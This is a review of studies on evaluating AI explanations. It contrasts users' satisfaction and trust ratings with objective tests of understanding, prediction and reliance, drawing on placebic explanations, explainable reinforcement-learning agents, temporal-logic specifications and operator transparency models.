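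In the second experiment, 60 participants each used two assistants. One always balanced preference and performance. If it predicted that the driver was about to take a wrong turn, it favoured the format with which the driver had made the fewest mistakes. Otherwise, it favoured the format the driver liked. For some participants, the other assistant chose formats based only on their preferences. These participants gave its explanations more positive feedback during the drive, but they accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes when using it. Afterwards, they seemed to think that the balanced assistant had suited their preferences better. Each comparison included only about 15 people, so this reversal is tentative, but it suggests that ratings taken during and after a task can favour different designs.

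## Explanations that satisfy without informing

People rated Silva and colleagues' agent fairly highly even when it explained nothing. When an agent does explain itself, people may still rate it more highly than their understanding warrants because they respond to the form of the explanation without taking in its content. They may also follow a good explanation of one decision and believe they understand the whole system.

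### From the photocopier to a nutrition app

A *placebic explanation* has the form of an explanation but adds no information about the agent's reasons. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, told others "because I'm in a rush", and told the rest "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone asking to use a photocopier.

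| Favour | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with the empty reason | Agreed with the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (the experimenter had fewer pages to copy) | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large (the experimenter had more pages) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people accept anything that sounds like a reason when little is at stake, but consider the reason itself when more is at stake. Later writers often cite the experiment as if any reason always worked, which the second row contradicts.

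The first row is also weak evidence because each cell had only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, gives a standard error of 14 points for the 33-point gap between 60% and 93%. It also discusses a partial replication from 1985 in which Folkes used somewhat different requests and did not get the same result.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, ten got placebic ones and ten got "real" ones. The placebic group was asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The group with real explanations was told the algorithm would use them to calculate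 figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and was shown how certain the system was of its recommendations.

The median rating out of 5 for the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 with no explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. For feeling that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, participants' median ratings were 3, 4 and 4. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

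Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With ten people per group, they sensibly avoid significance tests, but a study this small also can't show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after placebic ones, so a larger study might have found a difference.

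The salad result has another likely cause. The placebic text included a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to this promise rather than to the empty reason that followed it ("since it was calculated by the algorithm").

The study did not test understanding. It could hardly have done so, because the researchers simulated the recommendations, and even the real explanations described a calculation that never happened.

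### When to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction*, by Shymanski and colleagues, reports a test with 189 people in the United States, found through Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. Participants saw the lifespan, basic benefit and marital status of imaginary people and tried to choose the age at which each should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money. Claiming at 62 brings smaller monthly payments over more years than waiting until 70. An existing online calculator supplied the right answers.

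Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age and their own error after each one. A third of the participants got no further help. The others also got a message that the researchers had written and presented as coming from an "AI agent".

| Scenario | Placebic explanation | Actionable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A single person who should claim at 70 | "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual" | "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later" |
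| A couple who should both claim at 62 | Their benefits, ages and lifespans "work together to determine the best times to file" | "Both spouses have short lifespans, so they should file earlier" |

The placebic messages repeat what the participant can already see on the screen. The actionable ones give a rule that also applies to other people. Participants then faced ten new scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy. This tested simulatability, because they had to work out what the calculator would recommend.

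| Average error per choice, in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant (*p* = .0025), at about 0.6 standard deviations. The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was less certain. It was significant for the bonuses people earned (*p* = .04) but not for their errors (*p* = .07), although the paper's abstract says that the actionable group did significantly better than both others.

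Most of the gap between the actionable and placebic groups already existed in the practice section, perhaps because people were learning from the actionable explanations as they practised. The errors on the first scenario, before anyone had read an explanation, would show whether the groups started out equal.

### Did satisfaction tell the explanations apart?

After the test, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Shymanski and colleagues averaged these responses into three ratings. The point differences below are rough calculations from the published statistics.

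| Rating | Example of a statement | How much higher with actionable than with placebic explanations | *p* | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice | "The practice section prepared me well for the test section" | 0.3 points | .45 | −.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent | "I enjoyed the AI agent" | 0.1 points | .84 | −.07 |
| Explanatory power | "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better" | 0.4 points | .09 | −.32 |

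None of the ratings differed reliably between the explanations. The researchers also tested whether the difference in satisfaction with the agent was small enough to ignore. This equivalence test indicated, by a narrow margin (*p* = .048), that the true difference was below half a point. This is good evidence that people can be just as satisfied with an agent whose explanations teach them nothing.

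The evidence against the other two ratings is weaker. People rated the actionable explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher for explanatory power. A study would need about 175 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and this one had 63. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they found neither a difference nor an equivalence here.

We should not expect a large difference in these ratings. Their correlation with test error is only about .32, so if people judged explanatory power entirely by how well they had done, two groups that differ by 0.6 standard deviations on the test would differ by about 0.6 × 0.32 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations in their ratings. The ratings may therefore contain some information about which explanation is better, but a designer would need several hundred users to detect it, whereas 126 were enough to detect the difference on the test.

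Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanations (*p* = .61). The researchers did not ask people without an agent to rate one, so this result may not conflict with the nutrition study, though it seems to.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics through puzzles. After a wrong move, a placebic explanation might say "This move is the most advantageous", while the actionable one for the same puzzle said "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Test scores, which combined the number of moves with the time taken, averaged .129 after actionable explanations and .102 after placebic ones. That is roughly the difference between a perfect two-move solution in 30 seconds and one in 48 seconds. No rating differed significantly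 between the groups, although actionable explanations tended to get the lowest ratings for explanatory power.

The chess result is less secure than the pension result. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. They kept about 56% of attempts in every group, so the exclusions probably did not create the difference. But the analysis seems to treat one person's results on several puzzles as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is (*p* = .024).

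### Explanations that people disliked

Several studies found that explanations don't always raise ratings, which suggests that people respond to more than an explanation's form. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in an image classification task underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

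Informative explanations can also lower satisfaction or trust. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual explanations or no explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation. Explanations of why the agent did one thing and not another led to higher trust than full explanations, although people did not consistently prefer them. The study's suggestion that people dislike long or complicated explanations is plausible but speculative.

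The apparent source of an explanation may also matter. According to Shymanski and colleagues, an experiment by Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine.

These results limit the idea without refuting it. The pension and chess messages were true, relevant and easy to read, and they contradicted nothing the participants believed. People seem quite good at noticing when an explanation clashes with what they expect, but much worse at noticing when they learn nothing new from it. Some text therefore won't raise ratings, but bland text that restates the decision may raise them about as much as a useful explanation.

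### Rating, explaining and rating again

Even a real explanation may leave people overconfident about how much they understand, because of the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
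2. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, with each step causing the next.
3. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after they tried to explain the items. Someone who uses a zip every day may realise only when writing an explanation that she can't say what the slider does to the teeth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also note that adults judge their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately.

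Part of the illusion may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. People may answer a question about how a device works by considering whether they can use it, and they rate their understanding lower when the wording makes clear that the question is about the mechanism. A nurse who says she understands a patrol robot may be right if she means she knows what to do when it sends an alarm, but a researcher who takes her to mean she knows how it detects a closed door will call her overconfident.

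The computer itself could add to the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as something they already know. The essay predicts that such illusions will grow as these sources become easier to use, but this is not an experimental result.

### Loan predictions, one row at a time

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Its explanations were feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the prediction.

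The average risk in the data was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. If her other details had together added 20 points, the prediction would have been 32 − 7 + 20 = 45%. The interface showed 16 applicants in a table, with red shading for details that raised the risk and blue for those that lowered it. Users could load new applicants or enter the details of an imaginary one.

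Each row is easy to follow because its contributions add up to the prediction. But the AI combined 100 decision trees, so how much one detail contributed could depend on the others. Having three dependants might lower the predicted risk a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. A user could therefore understand every row she had seen and still be unable to predict the next one.

The study had two groups. A moderator used video calls to guide 40 people recruited through a university mailing list. Another 107 people, nearly all with degrees, took part online by themselves. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

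| Stage | Average rating, moderated group | Average rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at predictions without explanations | (stage not used) | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote an account of how the AI makes its predictions | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results, with the AI's answers and explanations | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight questions described an applicant and asked which of five ranges the AI's prediction would fall into, such as 0–20% or 81–100%. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people had learned a little about the AI.

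The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding by 0.42 points, a significant increase. After seeing their test results, these participants rated their understanding lower than they had at the start. They may still have learned something, but Chromik and colleagues didn't test them before the explanations or include an untrained comparison group, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved objective understanding.

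It is also hard to say how much too high the early ratings were. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the applicant's details, and a 7 meant knowing the exact effect of each detail and how they interact, so a participant who chose 4 had not claimed to be able to predict exact risks. The scoring was also strict, because choosing 21–40% when the AI predicted 11% counted as simply wrong. Participants' answers were on average 1.1 to 1.2 ranges from the correct one, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because the test demanded more than they had claimed to know.

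### What people supplied for themselves

An explanation of one prediction doesn't give the general rule, so users have to infer it. Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they explored the table, which gives some idea of how they inferred it.

All the participants noticed that details could interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much this mattered. Some remembered fragments as rules, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked another detail, such as gender, that had also affected the prediction. Others assumed that an effect must always run in the same direction, so that if two dependants changed the risk one way, having none should change it the other way. When they met an applicant who broke this pattern, they called the AI "illogical" instead of doubting their assumption.

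The interface also hid any effect smaller than one percentage point, which kept the table readable. But a user who sees no shading for a detail may conclude that the AI generally ignores it, when a detail with a negligible effect on one applicant could matter for another. The published observations from these six people don't show how often that happened. Researchers could find out by asking participants about unshaded details and checking whether they were as confident about those as about the shaded ones.

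### Does a test make ratings more accurate?

A defender of questionnaires could reply that these studies show only that researchers ask at the wrong time. Users who give a rating before a test are guessing about something they have never tried, and their ratings may be much better calibrated once they know how the test went.

Chromik and colleagues' results support only part of this. Ratings barely changed after participants answered the questions, rising by 0.15 points in the moderated group and 0.02 online, which gives no sign that struggling with the questions made people aware of what they didn't know. Ratings fell only after participants saw their results, by 0.37 points in the moderated group and 0.99 online. A test without feedback may therefore leave an inflated rating unchanged.

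Writing an account of the AI lowered the moderated group's ratings by 0.65 points, which is consistent with Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. It had no significant effect online. The online participants spent less time on it (6.7 minutes on average, compared with 10.9) and had no moderator watching, so they probably thought less hard about what they wrote. This matters because many studies of explanations use online participants.

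Users' ratings can also fall on average without becoming better calibrated. Suppose two users both rate their understanding 5, but one gets five answers right and the other gets one. If both lower their ratings to 4, we still can't tell from the ratings who understands the AI better. If the first stays at 5 and the second drops to 3, the user who understands the AI better has the higher rating.

There is some evidence of the second pattern. The more questions people had answered correctly, the less they lowered their ratings, so the final ratings should follow the scores more closely than the earlier ratings did. But online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had five of the eight answers right, almost twice the average score. People also gave their final ratings just after the researchers told them their scores, so those ratings partly repeat the scores.

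Some of the fall in ratings may have nothing to do with the AI. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people lower their ratings of how well they understand one thing after trying to explain something unrelated. Failing at a hard task seems to make people more modest in general. That would lower inflated ratings without helping a researcher find the users who are most mistaken.

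The pension study offers a further check because its participants saw their errors throughout the test and gave their ratings afterwards. Test errors accounted for about 15% of the variation in satisfaction with the practice, about 10% in ratings of explanatory power, and less than 1% in satisfaction with the agent. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference, since feedback can improve only ratings of something it reveals. People can judge from their results whether the practice prepared them well, but those results have little bearing on whether they enjoyed the agent.

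Even ratings that tracked performance did not reliably identify the better explanation. People in the chess study also saw whether their moves were right and rated the agent after the test, but their ratings did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Participants who see their results know how well they did, but not how well they would have done with a different explanation. Ratings given after feedback can therefore rank users moderately well and still rank explanation designs poorly.

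None of these experiments randomly assigned when people rated their understanding, which would be the cleanest way to measure the benefit of waiting until after the test to ask. An easier first check would be to compare how well the earlier and later ratings in the 2025 study of group recommendations predicted people's scores.

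## Game-playing agents: prediction, faithfulness and perceived usefulness

Unlike a loan predictor, which makes one judgement about each applicant, a game-playing agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Many such agents learn through *reinforcement learning*. The agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives points, called rewards, for good outcomes such as destroying an enemy building. Over thousands of games, it adjusts its choices towards those that bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every situation. In all but the simplest games, the policy is usually a neural network, in which thousands or millions of numbers jointly determine each action. A programmer who inspects every number may still not know why the agent attacked the fort rather than the tank.

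Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained in this way. Their evaluation without users found problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. In their evaluation with users, the perceived usefulness of the three kinds of explanation differed between predicting the agent's behaviour and understanding it. So if a designer asks users only whether an explanation is useful, the answer may depend on which of these they have in mind. This result concerns perceived usefulness, so it doesn't by itself show which explanation made users' predictions more accurate.

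Researchers can test faithfulness without users, for example by changing the inputs an explanation names as important and checking whether the agent's action changes. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for explanations of such agents, focuses on faithfulness, which it calls fidelity, and on stability, roughly whether similar situations produce similar explanations. It warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive.

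*XRL-Bench* classifies tests without users as "objective" and evaluations of people's mental models as "subjective". Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead use "objective" for tests of users and "subjective" for ratings. An "objectively better" explanation in this field may therefore be one that is more faithful or one that helps people more, and these can be different explanations.

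### A causal explanation of StarCraft

An older study shows how a causal explanation can predict an agent's actions well without describing how the agent chooses them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with four actions to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack each other.

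The researchers drew a graph by hand to show what affects what in the game. For example, supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. A program then used the agent's recorded games to estimate the strength of each effect. If someone asked why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks, the program compared the current number of depots (one) with the best number under the model (three). The resulting explanation was that more depots were desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

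Madumal and colleagues first checked by computer whether the model could predict the agent's next action. The model found the game variable furthest from its predicted value and chose the action that would change it. Its predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft and about 57% to 86% of the time in five simpler environments. Random guessing among four actions would be right 25% of the time, but the agent may have used one action much more often than the others, which would make 94.7% less impressive.

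They describe this as a check that the models are "faithful to the problem", which is different from being faithful to the agent. The agent was *model-free*, meaning that it had learned which actions lead to reward without learning a model of what they cause. It did not compare the number of depots with an ideal number or trace a depot's effects through to a destroyed building. The explanation gives a good reason for the action, but the agent didn't choose the action for that reason. Heinrich and colleagues' causal explanations may have had different faults, but causal explanations can be unfaithful in this way. Developers have begun to test for this, and *CausalXRL*, a 2026 method, includes a quantitative analysis of its explanations' fidelity.

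Madumal and colleagues also tested 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five clips, with explanations in three of the groups, then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average prediction score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
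| Names a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanation did significantly better than no explanation (*p* = .006) and than naming a variable (*p* = .034). Ratings partly matched this result. On a 5-point scale, people rated the causal explanation significantly higher than the one that named a variable for completeness (by 0.9 points), detail (1.0) and satisfaction (0.7). But the rating for understanding, the question closest to what the researchers had tested, was only 0.4 points higher, which was not significant (*p* = .32).

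Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, including ratings of how predictable the agent was, even though one group had just predicted it better than another. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and average ratings tended to be higher for the causal explanations. Madumal and colleagues also suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case a better explanation would not be expected to raise trust.

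The article also reports the scores with no points given for "I don't know". This lowers the four averages by 0.1 points or less, so participants must have chosen that answer only about six times in 960, although about 40% of their predictions were wrong. They may have seen no harm in guessing, but the low count suggests that offering this option is not enough to reveal what people don't know.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

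Two tests of the same people can also give conflicting results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed 124 students a small strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects at each decision. For each possible attack, the agent estimated the eventual points in six categories, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts, and it chose the attack with the highest total.

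One group saw these estimates as bars, with one bar for each type of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect the estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

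People who had seen both displays described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither (*p* = .005). Part of this advantage may come from people repeating what was on the screen. One of the main ideas on the list was that the agent tries to maximize its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned it had seen the reward bars, which show predicted points.

No display gave a consistent advantage in prediction, and people did not get better at predicting over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the group with both displays predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people with both displays had too much information to cope with. The order of the groups is weak evidence for this, because even if the displays made no difference, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing that order at three or more decisions. The timing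 is more convincing evidence, because people with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### A rule that predicts the agent but misdescribes it

At one of those three decisions, a student who had seen no explanations correctly predicted the agent's target by picking the enemy with the lowest health. Suppose the game had given the explanation "The agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health." The table compares this rule with what the agent does, using invented numbers and combining the six types of reward into three.

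| Decision | Target | Health | Points for damage | Points for destruction | Harm to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak fort | 20 | 20 | 100 | −60 | **60** |
| | Strong fort | 90 | 40 | 20 | −60 | 0 |
| Second | Weak tank | 20 | 10 | 30 | −60 | −20 |
| | Stronger fort | 50 | 30 | 70 | −60 | **40** |

At the first decision, the agent attacks the weak fort, as the rule predicts. But it does so because the weak fort has the higher total, which comes mostly from the points for destroying it. Low health matters only because it makes destruction likely. At the second decision, the tank has the lowest health, but the agent attacks the fort because it is worth more. In the experiment, 77% of participants wrongly predicted the agent's choice in a similar situation, many of them expecting it to attack a weak enemy tank.

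If eight out of ten decisions in a test resemble the first one, a person who relies on the rule will score 80%. A person who knows that the agent adds up predicted points, but can't estimate them, may well score lower. A test of simulatability would then favour the unfaithful explanation. This won't be clear unless the test includes situations where the rule and the real process lead to different choices.

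The "Harm to friends" column shows the opposite problem. It is −60 for every target, so anyone predicting the agent's choice can ignore it, but a programmer may need to see it. Anderson and colleagues' agent did predict large penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training and its estimates still reflected those attacks. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the reward bars.

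So the better explanation depends on what people need it for. The simple rule may be enough for a player who only wants to predict the agent's next strike. But someone checking whether the agent is safe to use in a new game needs the faithful account, because a change in the game's rules could make those penalties matter. The same conflict arises with the reasoning text of language models.

### Formal rules that people could not check

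One way to avoid the conflict is to have the agent follow a policy that people can read. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, point out that a decision tree derived from a neural network may only approximate the network's policy. The self-driving car in their study learned its policy as a tree, so the tree is the policy itself.

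Formal specifications are exact rules about what a robot must or must not do and when, written in a logical language such as signal temporal logic (STL). If a planner accepts only movements that satisfy the rules, the rules faithfully describe the limits on the robot's behaviour. Many researchers also call them interpretable, because every symbol has a definite meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

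Siu and colleagues therefore tested 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team. For each one, they had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

For example, suppose a specification says that blue must always stay two squares away from red players and must reach the flag within 20 steps. To win, blue also has to carry the flag home, which the specification doesn't require. A blue player that picks up the flag and then stands still satisfies the specification without winning, so the specification is invalid. A participant who imagines one winning plan and doesn't consider others will call it valid.

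Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. They tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and they were wrong more often than right when blue could lose. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the participants did.

Participants were only slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, by 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. People more familiar with the subject did score somewhat higher (a correlation of .28), so the experts' confidence had some basis, but it didn't help identify which of their answers to check. Participants also tended to prefer specifications in English to formulas or decision trees, although the format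 did not significantly affect their accuracy.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the result by making people work through examples. To answer "valid", participants in two of the three groups first had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won. To answer "invalid", they first had to draw one that obeyed the rules and lost. One of these groups also learned whether its routes obeyed the rules. The two groups were right 66% and 67% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 62% for the group that drew nothing.

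These scores are higher than the 45% in the earlier study, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The analysis covered about 45 people, too few to detect an improvement of much less than 15 percentage points. The exercise may also have been a poor way to stop people from approving too readily, since three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. Telling people to search for a losing route every time might work better.

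Other recent work suggests that an explainable policy may not be enough to help people. In 2026, Fernandes and Sardinha gave experienced gamers real-time explanations from an AI teammate whose learned policy was explainable by design, and found no significant benefit for performance.

### Working out what an agent wants

All these tests concern what the agent will do or is allowed to do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents on the arcade game Ms. Pacman with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions about the agent's goal with each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of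 the time. Participants also rated each kind of explanation on a 5-point scale.

| What participants saw | Correct goals | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
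| Map of the image regions that influenced the action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People did best on the test with videos and also rated them highest. Expected rewards came second on the test but last in the ratings. This reversal is uncertain, because their test lead over the sentences was only about two standard errors. The lead came largely from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people could recognise because its expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, accuracy with expected rewards was close to guessing.

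The comparison between videos and sentences is much clearer. People rated them almost equally for help in understanding the goal (3.56 and 3.50), although accuracy was 53.0% with videos and 28.7% with sentences. The sentences described only the next action, so they unsurprisingly revealed little about the goal. But people were rating help with the goal specifically, and they still felt that the sentences had helped.

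Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. Calculations from the published counts show that people using the videos were right 57% of the time when they were confident or very confident and 38% of the time when they were unconfident or very unconfident. With the sentences, they were confident or very confident about 220 of 400 answers, but only 28% of those were right, which was no better than for their other answers. Confidence therefore tracked accuracy with the videos, which had taught people something about the goal, but not with the sentences. A researcher who doesn't yet know whether an explanation works can't tell from the ratings alone whether they track accuracy.

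Showing people what an agent does also helped in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which compared ways of demonstrating how an agent had changed after human feedback. Side-by-side demonstrations chosen to contrast the old and new behaviour helped people judge the change more accurately. They also made people's trust better calibrated and countered the assumption that feedback always improves an agent.

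## Operators and passengers: trust ratings against reliance and performance

Unlike the people who predicted what game-playing agents would do, operators who supervise unmanned vehicles depend on the software that plans the vehicles' missions, and passengers depend on the car. In these settings, researchers usually ask people how much they trust the system. Trust ratings are harder to interpret than ratings of understanding, because more trust is not always better.

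### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Several experiments with operators use a US Army Research Laboratory model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. It describes what an interface must show for an operator to do the same with an agent. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

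| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Boat 2 will search the north pier |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it considered | Boat 2 is the fastest vehicle with a camera, and the drone is low on fuel |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, the chance of success and any uncertainty | Boat 2 should arrive in six minutes, but the weather report is two hours old |

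Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, rather than all three levels. They also expected extra information to increase workload, since operators have to read it, unless the interface saved them effort elsewhere, for example by calculating the chance of success.

In this model, transparency is how well the interface enables an operator to understand the agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Experimenters in this field who report "high transparency" therefore usually mean that the screen showed more information about the agent, not necessarily that operators found the agent easy to understand or actually understood it.

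### Why more trust is not better in itself

An agent's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or refuse it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance (also called disuse) |
| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance (also called misuse) | Correct rejection |

Chen and colleagues use a longer version of this table, with a fifth outcome in which the operator correctly rejects a wrong plan but replaces it with another wrong one.

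More trust tends to move people from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. That helps in the top row and hurts in the bottom row. Suppose the agent is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the operator follows right advice with probability $a$ and refuses wrong advice with probability $r$. The share of good decisions about whether to follow the agent is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

If extra trust makes the operator follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount $d$, this share changes by $(2p-1)\,d$. The gain is zero if the agent is right half the time, and the operator does worse if it is right less often. The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally, although following a bad plan may do far more harm than ignoring a good one.

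When the agent is nearly always right, overall performance can hide over-reliance. An operator who follows every recommendation from an agent that is right 95% of the time will make good decisions 95% of the time but catch none of the agent's errors. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to report the two rows of the table separately.

Chen and colleagues want operators' trust to match an agent's reliability, which is known as calibrated trust. They say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator should trust an agent less if the interface reveals that it is unreliable. But a trust rating can't be compared directly with an agent's accuracy, so it is easier to assess calibration by counting how often people follow good and bad advice.

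### One operator and several unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the three-level model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first and second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions in each of three transparency conditions, which showed one, two or all three levels of information. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

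Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the level of transparency. Neither self-reported nor objective workload rose, and people took no longer to respond. Ratings and performance clearly gave the same ranking of the designs, and the results suggest that the extra reading was less of a burden than the model had implied.

The result for overall performance leaves open which kind of decision improved. Someone who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%. Now take a hypothetical operator who follows 70% of the right plans and refuses 60% of the wrong ones, which gives 66% good decisions. Two quite different changes would raise that to 71%:

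- The operator follows everything more often, so that correct acceptance rises from 70% to 90% but correct rejection falls from 60% to 40%.
- The operator gets better at spotting wrong plans, so that correct rejection rises from 60% to 73% and correct acceptance stays at 70%.

Trust ratings might well rise in the first case and stay level in the second, even though only the second operator has learned to tell good plans from bad ones.

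The agent was wrong equally often at every level, so greater reliability can't explain the rise in trust in the actual experiment. Participants may have been responding to a fuller and more professional display. But it is also reasonable to trust an agent more when you can see its reasons and doubts, because you have a better chance of catching its mistakes.

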